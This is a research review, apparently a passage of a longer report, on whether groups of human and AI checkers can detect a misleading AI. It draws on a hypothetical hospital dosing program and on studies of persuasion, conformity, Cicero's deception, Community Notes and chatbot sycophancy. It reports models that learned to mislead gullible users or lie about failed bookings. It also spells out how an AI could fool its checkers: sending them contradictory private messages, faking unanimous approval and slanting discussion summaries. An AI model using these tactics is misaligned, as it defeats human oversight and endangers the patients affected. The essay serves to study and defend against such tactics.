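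Hackenburg and Margetts, in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), say they never concluded that personalisation cannot make AI more persuasive. GPT-4 is now an old model, and they expect that stronger models or other methods might benefit from it. If personalisation does help, telling people about it may not remove the advantage. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested pop-up warnings on political advertisements matched to people's personalities, and the matched advertisements still had a persuasive advantage.

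All these studies tailored messages to people's demographics, politics or personality. The hospital's AI could instead tailor its messages to what each checker can verify. It might send the pharmacist a careful account of the dose formula, which she would find correct, and cover the handling of patient records in one reassuring sentence. Knowing what she can verify could help a misleading AI more than knowing that she is an extravert, but none of these experiments tested this.

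### Misleading only the people who can be misled

Information about people could help an AI choose whom to mislead, even if tailoring doesn't make an argument stronger. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to earn a thumbs-up from users played by other language models.

In one setting, users described a problem such as a temptation to take drugs. Most gave good ratings for sensible advice, but 2% gave good ratings when the model encouraged harmful behaviour. Background descriptions made these susceptible users seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the rest seem independent. After training, the model encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. In another test, it still learned to do this when the descriptions didn't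 mention gullibility.

A model can earn good ratings from both groups of users only by treating them differently. Encouraging everyone would please 2% of users but lose the approval of the other 98%, and giving everyone sensible advice would fail to please the 2%. Training therefore rewards the model for using any cue that tells the groups apart.

This makes the behaviour hard to find. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as before training. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible user.

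Removing bad examples from the training data helped in some settings and backfired in others. In a second setting, a user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed without the user seeing. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to filter out harmful conversations, the first model no longer learned to lie, but it learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

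The users were simulated, so the experiment shows what training rewards if such people exist, but not how many real people rate answers this way. Williams and colleagues also think paid raters are less exposed than ordinary users, because a model in training usually has no information about the person who will rate its answers. They make an exception for raters who talk to the model themselves, since the conversation reveals information about them.

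The hospital's checkers would be in that position if they questioned the AI one by one. Under majority rule, the AI would need to mislead only two of them. Suppose the programmer catches every false statement, so the AI learns to be accurate with him and less careful with the other two. He might then sincerely tell his colleagues that the AI has always been reliable.

### Cicero's private negotiations

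*Diplomacy* players negotiate in private, which is how Meta's Cicero could promise to defend England while planning an invasion with Germany.

Meta had tried to prevent this. It trained Cicero on a "truthful" subset of its data and to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make, and described the result as "largely honest and helpful". The 2023 survey *AI Deception* used game transcripts to argue that these efforts had failed. For example, Cicero agreed on a demilitarised zone with England, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. When a system failure stopped Cicero from playing for ten minutes and another player asked where it had been, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

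The survey picked out striking cases, so it doesn't show how often Cicero did this. It also doesn't show how much the deception helped. Cicero won the game against England and Germany with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up, but it was a strong player in other respects.

England could have discovered the plan if Germany had shown it Cicero's messages, but Germany was part of the plan and expected to gain from it. Members of a verification group all want the right verdict, so they have no such reason to keep an AI's messages to themselves. It is still unclear whether they would mention the messages that matter.

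### What groups leave unsaid

Psychologists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s with the hidden-profile task. A group has to choose one of several options. Some facts are known to every member, and each of the other facts is known to only one. The shared facts favour a wrong option, and only the full set shows which is right. Members usually don't know which of their facts the others also have.

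Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example with three possible places of refuge, called West City, East Town and North Hill. All four members know that West City has well-supplied hotels and can be reached by a bridge, that East Town has shelter and volunteers and can be reached by a tunnel, and that North Hill has only a school without much privacy and a mudslide on its walking trails. Each member also knows one more fact:

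- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A large fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together mean the bridge is about to flood, and the last two mean the tunnel is blocked, so North Hill is the right choice. A member who knows only that the river is high has little reason to think this is decisive and may never mention it.

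Li and colleagues tested people on three tasks of this kind. Only 12.5% of their answers were right before discussion, and 38.5% were right after it. People who had all the facts from the start were right 60.4% of the time, so discussion recovered only about half of the accuracy that the group lost by splitting the facts among its members.

Using AI systems as checkers might not solve this. On a larger set of 65 tasks, groups of AI agents were right 30.1% of the time when the facts were split among them, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. The agents could use a fact once one of them had mentioned it, but they rarely asked what the others might know. Larger groups did worse. The agents did substantially better when they communicated in a more structured way.

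*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on habits that hinder human groups in these tasks. The research found that people mention shared facts more often than private ones, and prefer to mention facts that support the option they already favour. Some say little because they expect others to do the work or are nervous about disagreeing.

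### AI facilitators in live groups

Alsobay and colleagues tested whether a facilitator could overcome these habits. They put 1,475 people into 281 live groups, each with five decision-makers, who had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. With each good fact counted as +1 and each bad one as −1, the best city, Eldoron, scored 6 across all 30 facts and its rival Myloria scored 2. But on the facts that any single member saw, Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2, so everyone started with a reason to prefer the wrong city.

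Some groups had no help, and some saw one message at the start encouraging them to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either an additional participant or GPT-4o, instructed to make sure everyone spoke and to keep track of the pros and cons. Neither kind of facilitator had any facts about the cities.

GPT-4o got groups to share more facts, but their decisions didn't improve. Groups with its help mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without it. Every member contributed a new fact in 61% of the groups with help, compared with 39% of the groups without it.

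| Help | Groups that chose the best city | Groups that would have chosen it by adding up the facts they mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 60% |
| One message at the start | 21% | 48% |
| Human facilitator | 30% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 63% |

The differences between the rows are small enough to be due to chance, but the gap between the columns is large. Even without help, most groups mentioned enough facts to identify the best city, but about half of those groups still didn't choose it. The groups' choices depended more on the facts about Myloria than on those about the other cities. This may be because each person kept judging everything by how it affected their first choice, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

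A second trial had a better result. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Each candidate had ten attributes. All three members saw four of them, and each member privately saw two more. Participants knew that the right candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. In some groups, GPT-5 posted messages that everyone could see, while in others each member had a private GPT-5 assistant. Both versions summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and argued for an alternative when a group seemed to agree too fast. Neither had access to the candidates' ratings.

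Without help, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) agreed on the right candidate. With either version of the AI, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did.

The two trials differed in ways that could explain their different results. In the first, every member began with a reason to favour the same wrong city. In the second, each member's facts favoured a different candidate, so the group had something to argue about from the start. The second trial also had an explicit rule for comparing candidates, whereas people choosing a city had to decide for themselves how much a good transport system or humid weather should count. GPT-5 sent a message only when it judged one would help, while GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds.

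The measures differed as well. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and groups with an AI were much more likely to agree unanimously on a candidate, whether right or wrong. Some of the improvement may therefore come from groups in which two members would have been right anyway and the AI helped persuade the third. A majority vote would have counted those groups as correct even without the AI.

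The hospital's situation could resemble either trial. If all three checkers read the same persuasive report, they start with the same wrong belief, as in the trial where sharing more facts didn't help. If the AI's private messages lead them to different verdicts, they have a reason to ask each other why. But a careful AI would avoid causing different verdicts, and could do so by persuading all three to approve for incompatible reasons.

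Both trials also used a facilitator with no stake in the outcome. If the hospital let the AI it was checking summarise the checkers' discussion, the AI could leave out the one remark that exposed it.

### Whether checkers would notice a contradiction

No published experiment seems to have given real checkers inconsistent messages from one AI and measured whether they noticed. The nearest evidence comes from the second trial, where some participants with private assistants complained that the AI "had different responses for every group member". But the messages were not designed to contradict each other, and the participants made this complaint in a survey after the task.

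The hiring task gives a very rough idea of how often people would mention a private message. Each group had six private facts about the best candidate, two per member. Groups without help mentioned 1.7 of them on average, or 28%. If the AI told the programmer and the pharmacist incompatible things, and each independently had a 28% chance of mentioning what they heard, the chance that at least one of them would do so is about 49%. With the public facilitator, groups mentioned 2.3 of the six facts, which would raise the chance to about 62%. The other checker would still have to spot the conflict and say so.

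Contradictions should be easier to catch than hidden profiles, because only one person has to speak and the listener needs no special knowledge. Someone who hears that the river is high learns nothing unless they also know about the dam and connect the two facts. But if the programmer says, "The AI told me that you're checking how weights reach the dose calculation," the pharmacist knows immediately that this is wrong.

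In hidden-profile tasks, however, researchers distribute the facts once and then leave the group alone. An AI could choose messages that the checkers are unlikely to discuss. For example, if it told each of two checkers that the other was checking the weights, neither would have a reason to bring the weights up. If they did discover the conflict, they might put it down to a misunderstanding, especially if the AI apologised and offered an explanation that reconciled the two messages.

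The hospital could make every message visible to all three checkers, so that nobody had to remember to mention anything. This would probably help, but the groups choosing a host city often had the decisive facts in their shared chat and still chose the wrong city. Somebody would therefore also have to compare the messages and look for conflicts.

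## Experiments on apparent agreement and pressure to conform

An AI can sway a checker by faking agreement among others, without making any argument about the program. If the hospital's AI tells the pharmacist that her colleagues or other AIs have approved the program, she has to weigh that against her own findings. Psychologists have studied this kind of decision since the 1950s, first in groups of people and more recently in groups of AIs.

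### One person against a unanimous group

In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch asked volunteers to match a line with another of the same length. The right answer was easy to see, but each group contained only one real volunteer. The others had agreed to give the same wrong answer aloud on 12 of the 18 trials. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) gives his results for groups of different sizes. Volunteers gave the wrong answer on 2.8% of those trials against one opponent, 12.8% against two and 33.3% against three. Every volunteer who faced three opponents gave in at least once, and at least one gave in all 12 times. Adding more opponents made little difference.

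The pressure weakened if even one other person sided with the volunteer, as Lee and Lee (2026) note in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*. At the hospital, an objection from the pharmacist could therefore help the programmer voice his own doubts, even if she has no new evidence.

Asch's volunteers could see the right answer, so many of those who gave in probably wanted to avoid standing out. A pharmacist who can't read code has a better reason to follow a programmer, because the programmer may know something she doesn't. The hospital's checkers might therefore conform more often than Asch's volunteers did.

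### When people see each other's answers

The majority in Asch's experiment was lying, but a group can also reach a wrong answer when everyone is honest. *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested this with students, who guessed which of two urns the experimenters were drawing from. One urn held two light balls and one dark, and the other held one light and two dark. Each student privately saw one ball and then made a guess that the others could hear. When earlier guesses clearly favoured one urn, most students followed them even if their own ball suggested the other, a pattern called an information cascade. Some cascades settled on the wrong urn, although students were paid for correct guesses and nobody had tried to mislead them.

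Numerical estimates can also converge without improving. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) had 144 students in Zurich estimate facts about Switzerland, such as its population density, five times in a row. When students saw other people's estimates between rounds, their own estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but their collective estimate didn't become reliably more accurate. Someone who saw only the final round might take the narrow range of estimates as a sign that the group knew the answer.

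Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) dispute how general this result is. In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, they found that group averages became more accurate when everyone had the same number of contacts. People whose first estimates were far off tended to revise them more than people who started close to the truth. When one person was connected to everyone else, the group moved towards that person's estimate, so its average became more or less accurate depending on where that estimate lay.

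Suppose the new dosing program gives a wrong dose to 10 patients in every 10,000, and the three checkers estimate 8, 12 and 40. Their average is 20. If the two accurate checkers move a tenth of the way towards that average and the third moves halfway, the new average is about 17, which is closer to the truth. If the AI instead tells each checker that the others think the answer is 40, and everyone moves halfway towards it, the average rises to 30. An AI that summarises the discussion for all three checkers is in the same position as the well-connected person in the network.

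### One, three or five AIs

*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports mixed results from earlier experiments with robots. One replication of Asch's experiment found no significant conformity to robots, but another did. In a third study, children conformed to a group of robots, while adults tended to resist. People who watched a robot persuade another agent also changed their preferences more than people the robot addressed directly.

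Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, tested whether several AI agents influence people more than one does. Just over 90 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other. They made the same arguments in the same order however many there were, so larger groups didn't provide more reasons.

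People who talked to three agents that disagreed with them moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people who talked to one such agent moved 0.16 points away from its view. When the researchers analysed the two topics separately, this difference appeared on only one of them.

Five agents didn't produce a significantly larger shift than one. Song and colleagues report that more people in this group rejected the agents' arguments and moved further from the agents' position. They suggest that five unanimous opponents threatened people's sense of choice and so made them resist, though they didn't test this explanation. But when asked how the agents had influenced them, 37% of those who faced five agents described some change of opinion, compared with 29% for three agents and 18% for one. With only about 30 people in each group, the finding that people resisted five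 agents may not be reliable.

People did feel more pressure to agree with a group of agents than with a single one. When the agents disagreed with them, they rated this pressure at an average of 2.9 out of 7 with one agent and 3.8 with either three or five. Part of the pressure came from an additional agent that hosted the discussion and pointed out that the others all agreed. The people who talked to five agents were also about seven years younger on average than the rest, and the younger people among them tended to report more pressure.

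Neither topic had a correct answer, so the experiment couldn't measure false acceptance.

### Keeping a correct answer

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, used questions with known answers. They recruited 348 participants through a Japanese website for freelancers. Each participant judged 50 cases of one kind, predicting either whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. For each case, participants read a short profile, gave an answer, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again.

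The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions about the profile. Each was right on 35 of the 50 cases. GPT-4o turned the factors behind each prediction into a short written explanation. None of the advisers was designed to mislead.

Before seeing any advice, people were right 64% of the time. People with three advisers did better than those with one on the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task, but people with five advisers did not do significantly better than those with one on any task.

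The next table covers people with three advisers, in cases where their first answer differed from the majority's advice. The first two columns of figures show how often people kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong, and the last two show how often they switched when the majority was right.

| Task | Kept a correct answer: advisers unanimous | Kept a correct answer: one adviser dissented | Accepted a correction: advisers unanimous | Accepted a correction: one adviser dissented |
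|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

People abandoned correct answers much more often when the advisers were unanimous, but they also accepted more corrections. In these disagreements, they were right slightly more often with unanimous advice than with divided advice on all three tasks, though the difference was statistically significant only on the income task.

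An AI could exploit this tendency if it could make its advisers unanimous whenever it made a false claim. Suppose the hospital's three checkers have each correctly concluded that the program is unsafe, and then see three AI reviews in favour of it. If each checker independently keeps their verdict 42% of the time, as on the reoffending task, a majority rejects the program only 38% of the time. If one AI reviewer dissents and each checker keeps their verdict 75% of the time, a majority rejects it 84% of the time.

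These figures may overstate the effect of a dissenter. Tsuchiya and Baba grouped the cases by what the decision trees predicted, rather than assigning unanimous or divided advice at random. When three trees all make the same mistake, the profile probably points to the wrong answer, so people may have abandoned correct answers partly because of what the profile showed and not only because the advisers agreed. The figures also rest on few decisions. On the reoffending task, people's scores for resisting unanimous wrong advice varied so widely that nearly everyone must have scored either 0% or 100%, presumably because most saw only one or two such cases.

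The results with five advisers are less encouraging about dissent. On the income task, people kept a correct answer 20% of the time against five unanimous advisers, 51% when one dissented and 68% when two did. Only the difference between no dissenters and two was significant, and the other tasks showed no significant differences. On the reoffending task, a single dissenter made people less likely to accept corrections, and their accuracy in disagreements fell from 67% to 37%. A dissenter makes a majority less convincing whether the majority is right or wrong, so dissent helps most when there is another reason to suspect the majority.

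In a second study, some people saw the three advisers with human faces, names and a conversational style. This made no significant difference to how accurate people were or how often they followed the advice.

### Going along and being convinced

A checker who approves the program under pressure may still privately think it is unsafe. Psychologists call this compliance, as opposed to conversion, in which the person's belief changes. The hospital could use a secret ballot to uncover the doubts of checkers who only complied, but this would not work for checkers whom the AI had convinced.

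Lee and Lee tried to separate the two. Each of their 127 participants joined three GPT-4o agents to discuss one factual statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and one question of values. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant's first opinion. In another, one opposed it and two supported it. The third condition began with the same split, but the two supporters changed sides during the last two of the four rounds. Participants gave their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50 before the discussion and after every round.

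On factual statements, opinions changed most when all three agents were opposed. The average change across the four rounds, estimated with the paper's statistical model, was about 31 points, compared with 24 when one agent was opposed and 18 when the agents changed sides. On questions of values, the arrangement of the agents made no detectable difference.

These figures count movement in either direction. The model's estimates of net movement away from the participant's first opinion are about 12 points with three opponents and 13 with one. Three opponents seem to have made some people give way and others hold their view more strongly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a unanimous group of AIs pulls people towards its view more than a lone dissenter does. More people switched sides at some point with three opponents (46%) than with one (26%), but this difference could be due to chance.

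Lee and Lee's questionnaire doesn't support their suggestion that a consistent lone dissenter may change beliefs more slowly but more deeply. After the experiment, people rated how far they had answered against their true beliefs and how far their beliefs had changed. Neither rating differed significantly between the three conditions. People generally reported little compliance, but someone who has just given in to pressure may not want to admit it, or may not have noticed.

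Some written comments raise doubts about how participants experienced the experiment. One participant who had faced three opposing agents wrote, "All AIs aligned with what I already thought." Others found the agreement suspicious and asked why nobody was raising a counterargument. The agents opposed each person's first opinion whether it was right or wrong, and the analysis measured how far people's opinions moved, not whether they ended up with the right answer.

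By the last round, the condition in which agents changed sides had raised people's confidence on factual statements more than the condition with a single dissenter. An AI that controls several reviewers could have two of them raise doubts and then say the evidence had convinced them, which might look like the result of careful checking. But some participants became suspicious when agents switched without an explanation.

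### Copies of one model as witnesses

Agreement among reviewers adds evidence only to the extent that they could have disagreed. Suppose three reviewers are each right 70% of the time, and the claim is equally likely to be true or false. If they err independently and all approve, the odds that the claim is true are (0.7 / 0.3)³, or about 13 to 1. If they are copies that always give the same answer, the second and third approvals add nothing, and the odds are 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. Li and Hai found that one model's repeated votes were almost identical, so real copies come close to this second case. Giving the copies different names, faces or writing styles doesn't make their errors more independent.

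Song and colleagues suggest that people already allow for this. Their participants felt more pressure from several agents than from one, but didn't report that the agents' opinions had informed them more. The researchers think people may see AI agents as products of the same underlying system and so treat their agreement as repetition. They didn't ask participants about this directly. The questions also had no correct answers, so people had less reason to treat the agents as sources of information.

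Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment suggests that people treat agreement among AIs as evidence when there is a right answer. On the income task, people whose first answer conflicted with the advice switched 54% of the time with one AI adviser and 84% of the time with three unanimous ones. One participant in another task said that when AIs repeatedly disagreed with them, "the majority seemed more correct".

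When the advisers unanimously contradicted them, people switched to the advice 84% of the time and ended up right in 57% of cases. Even if the advisers were right every time people ignored them, they were right in at most about 73% of these cases (57 + 16). By comparison, three advisers who are each right 70% of the time, and whose errors are independent of one another and of the participant's, should be right in about 88% of cases when they all contradict someone who is right 64% of the time. The actual advisers' agreement was weaker evidence that they were right, probably because all the decision trees had learned from the same 500 examples.

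This doesn't prove that people trusted the advisers too much. Advisers who are right in 73% of disagreements would still be worth following, and the true figure could be lower. The researchers also didn't vary what they told people about how the advisers were related. A direct test would show everyone the same three approvals, but tell some people they came from copies of one model and others they came from separately built systems.

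Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, analysed what the same 127 people wrote about their agents. Some considered whether the agents were independent, and either discounted supportive agents as "yes-men" or concluded that agents that repeated themselves were applying coordinated pressure. But they judged by style. If an AI gave each copy its own reasons and had the copies disagree over small points, they could seem independent to people who rely on such signs.

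### False agreement among people

An AI might have more influence if it said that other people agreed. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) compared the influence of a human majority with that of a single AI. In one condition, a participant joined a video call with six actors posing as fellow participants, who all gave the same unusual answers to moral dilemmas. In two others, participants heard recorded answers from a supposed AI, with or without reasons. The researchers report that the AI with reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, and more than the AI without reasons.

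However, their measure is hard to interpret. They describe it as the distance between a participant's answers and the answers predicted from a control group that nobody had influenced, yet they count a smaller distance as more conformity. The dilemmas also had no correct answers, and each session again had only one real participant.

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied groups that included several real people. Over 40 rounds, people and AI agents met in random pairs, described the same abstract shape, and then saw each other's descriptions. When agents made up an eighth of the group, its final descriptions were more alike than those of a group with only people. When agents made up a third or a half, the descriptions were less alike. At three-quarters, agreement was high again, but people had moved towards the agents' way of describing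 the shape.

The agents' descriptions were much more alike than people's from the start, so the agents influenced the group as a bloc without coordinating. People at first resisted wording from partners they took for AIs, but adopted it as more of the group used it. The groups were agreeing on wording, which has no true or false answer, and the agents had no instructions to mislead. The condition with the fewest agents had only three, among about 21 people.

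None of these experiments gave several real checkers a false report about what the other checkers thought and then combined their verdicts. In Asch's experiment, the volunteer's error couldn't change the group's answer, because the group was already wrong. At the hospital, all three checkers would be real, and the AI could privately tell each one that the other two had approved the program. If each checker correctly thought the program was unsafe but independently gave way as often as Asch's volunteers did against two opponents (12.8%), a majority would approve it about 4% of the time. If each gave way a third of the time, the figure would be about 26%. Checkers who were unsure of their own findings would probably give way more often than Asch's volunteers, who could see the right answer.

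Unlike Asch's volunteers, the hospital's checkers can also defend themselves by asking each other whether the AI's report is true. If the pharmacist asks before anyone has voted, she will learn that the programmer hasn't approved anything. But if she asks afterwards, the false report may already have led all three to approve, and each would then honestly confirm what the AI had said about them.

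## What has been observed outside the laboratory

Groups of people already judge AI output every day. Public records exist for a fact-checking programme on the social network X, services where users rate chatbots' answers, a debating forum on Reddit and open-source software projects. Unlike most of the experiments, these records cover real groups with real stakes, but they usually show whether people approved something, not whether it was true.

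### How Community Notes decides what to show

In X's Community Notes programme, volunteers propose short notes that correct a misleading post or add context. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows it publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. AI systems have been able to propose notes since September 2025, but only people can rate notes.

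Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, outline the rule. An algorithm fits a formula to everyone's ratings:

rating = μ + rater's generosity + note's general appeal + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant),

where μ is the overall tendency to rate notes as helpful. The algorithm infers the other quantities from the pattern of ratings, and it uses viewpoint and slant to explain as much of the variation as possible. X shows a note if its general appeal is high enough.

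Suppose "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, μ plus generosity is 0.4 for everyone, and viewpoints are +1 on one political side and −1 on the other. If one side rates a note 1 and the other 0, the formula fits with a slant of 0.5 and a general appeal of 0.1, because 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0. The appeal stays at about 0.1 even if 90% of the raters are on the side that likes the note, which would make its average rating 0.9. A note that both sides rate 0.8 on average has no slant and an appeal of 0.4, so it does much better.

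The rule therefore corrects only for mistakes that one side makes and the other doesn't. If a calm tone and a familiar source raise everybody's rating by 0.2 whether or not the note is true, the rule counts the whole 0.2 as general appeal.

Raters who work together can also distort the result. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) considers a population in which a quarter of the raters are bad and coordinate with each other. Among unpublished notes, those the bad raters targeted were almost 235% more helpful than expected, compared with about 30% for the others.

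### An AI writer that learns from the raters

Li and colleagues, three of whom worked on Community Notes at X, favoured AI writers. But they warned that a model optimised for high scores might learn to write notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are inaccurate, which they called "helpfulness hacking". They expected the risk to grow as models got better at assembling apparent evidence for almost any claim. They also proposed a form of RLHF in which a reward model predicts how different kinds of users would rate a note, and the AI writer is rewarded for the note's predicted general appeal. Like ordinary RLHF, this could reinforce weaknesses that raters share.

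A year later, an AI writer that learns from raters was producing most of the notes that X showed. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes this system, the Community Writer. The paper comes from the team that built it, at the company that runs the programme. From 2 to 29 June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters approved. On posts where both it and another writer proposed a note that stayed up, it wrote the first note 60% of the time.

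The system uses people's approval, actual or predicted, at nearly every stage of its work. The team trained one of its two writing models on what people had previously found helpful. Other components predict whether raters will like a draft and discard drafts that seem likely to fail. In the largest of the four streams of posts that X supplies, the system drafted notes for 76,787 posts, submitted notes on 8,981 and won approval on 946. After submitting a note, it checks the ratings every minute and may delete the note after as few as three ratings if it predicts the note will fail.

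Developers who don't train on ratings face similar pressure, because X limits how many notes an AI writer may submit based on its past results. The limit depends on the writer's hit rate, which is the number of approved notes minus the number of rejected ones, divided by the total. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, while one with 20% may submit 500. Writers that please raters therefore supply more of the notes, whatever their developers intended.

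Miller and colleagues measured approval, speed, views and how many ratings the notes used, but not how many approved notes were accurate. They cite a 2024 study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but it appeared before X allowed AI writers. One of the system's filters compares a note's sources with the images or video in the post, which should catch some errors. Still, a false note that got past the filter and persuaded both sides would count as a success on every measure in the paper.

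On 42% of posts with an approved note, only AI systems had proposed one. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI's note, found it helpful and decided not to write another. It may also be that no person with relevant knowledge looked at the post, or that people are writing fewer notes because AI systems usually propose one first. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

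The programme may also look more varied than it is. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and described a small group of hobbyists and researchers as increasingly powerful. But Miller and colleagues say that the Community Writer uses several accounts, so readers who see notes from different accounts may overestimate the number of independent writers. The extra accounts don't create false votes, because AI systems can't rate notes.

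### Whether AI-written notes are better

Two evaluations seem to conflict on whether raters approve AI-written notes more often than human ones. The R Street Institute, a think tank, counted every note from September 2025 to March 2026 in *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026). Raters approved 18.0% of the AI-written notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Li and Bakker, in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters approved 13.1% of the AI's notes and 18.0% of the human ones.

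The choice of posts probably explains much of this difference. AI writers receive posts that users have already flagged, so their notes may have a better chance than the average human note, which can concern any post. When Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, the AI was at a disadvantage. Two-thirds of the human notes on those posts came first, and they collected more ratings. The algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

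To allow for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI's notes then scored slightly higher than the human notes (0.21 against 0.18), but there was no significant difference in how many would have been approved. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the two ratings were equal 71.0% of the time. The AI note got the higher rating 15.8% of the time and the human note 13.2%.

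Raters could also tick reasons for their ratings. The table shows averages for posts that had both kinds of note. The first two rows are shares of the favourable or partly favourable ratings, and the others are shares of the unfavourable or partly favourable ones.

| Reason | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% |
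| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |

The AI's notes did better on sources and tone, but raters who found fault with a note were about equally likely to call it incorrect whether the AI or a human wrote it. Since the AI's notes received fewer unfavourable ratings, raters may still have called them incorrect less often overall. The experiments on style cues showed why a reputation for good sources and a neutral tone can mislead people, but in this case the reputation had some basis. An independent rating service gave the websites cited by the AI a higher average score for factual reporting than those cited by the human writers (3.48 against 3.21 on a scale from 0 to 5), although it covered only 58% of the AI's links and 38% of the human writers'. Li and Bakker didn't report whether the linked pages supported the notes' claims.

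Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, came closer to measuring false acceptance. They had AI judges assess whether human-written health notes that the crowd had approved cited relevant evidence, represented it correctly and were helpful. About 73% of the notes passed all three tests, and Wu and colleagues conclude that voters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. But the remaining 27% is not a false acceptance rate, because a true note could fail for being unhelpful. The test of correctness also compared each note with its own sources, which could be wrong. Where the AI judges disagreed with the crowd, someone would still need to check which was right.

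Individual cases give firmer evidence of whether a note was true. In October 2025, an AI writer proposed a note claiming that video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025) reports that the BBC and the fact-checking company NewsGuard established that the video was new. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of the draft spread, and a US senator wrote a post based on it that he later deleted. Raters also rejected AI-written notes that seemed not to reflect Donald Trump's return to the presidency. These cases show that raters can stop a false note, but the errors were easy to check, so it remains unclear how raters would handle subtle ones.

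From the R Street Institute's figures, we calculate that about 80% of AI-written notes received too few ratings for a verdict. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, by the developer of an AI that writes notes on election rumours, reports that accuracy doesn't guarantee approval either. We therefore can't infer from a low approval rate how many false notes the raters caught.

AI systems may also get more than one attempt. The Community Writer can submit a revised note one hour and three hours after the first if raters haven't approved it. In February 2026, X introduced notes that an AI drafts and revises in response to raters' scores and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines these notes. Such feedback could help a model remove a mistake or find wording that raters no longer object to.

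### Public votes on chatbots

Chatbot Arena, whose votes Wen and colleagues used as a reward, shows users pairs of answers from unnamed models and ranks the models by which answers users choose. In August 2024 its operators estimated how much style affected the votes by adding each pair's differences in length, headings, bold text and lists to the statistical model behind the ranking. Longer answers won more often, and length mattered much more than formatting. When the operators adjusted for style, some small models with long, heavily formatted answers fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose.

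This doesn't show that voters were fooled. The operators acknowledged that longer answers may contain more useful information, and they had not randomly assigned length or formatting. Most questions also had no recorded correct answer. Thousands of people vote, but usually only one person judges any particular pair of answers, so the ranking can't show whether several people checking the same claim would have corrected each other.

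Developers have a reason to optimise their models to win votes. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, optimised for conversation, and it reached second place. The public version later ranked about 30 places lower. The two versions differed in more than style, so the gap doesn't measure how much of the experimental version's success came from pleasing voters without helping them.

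On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become markedly more sycophantic. On 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the updated model flattered people and could also validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions.

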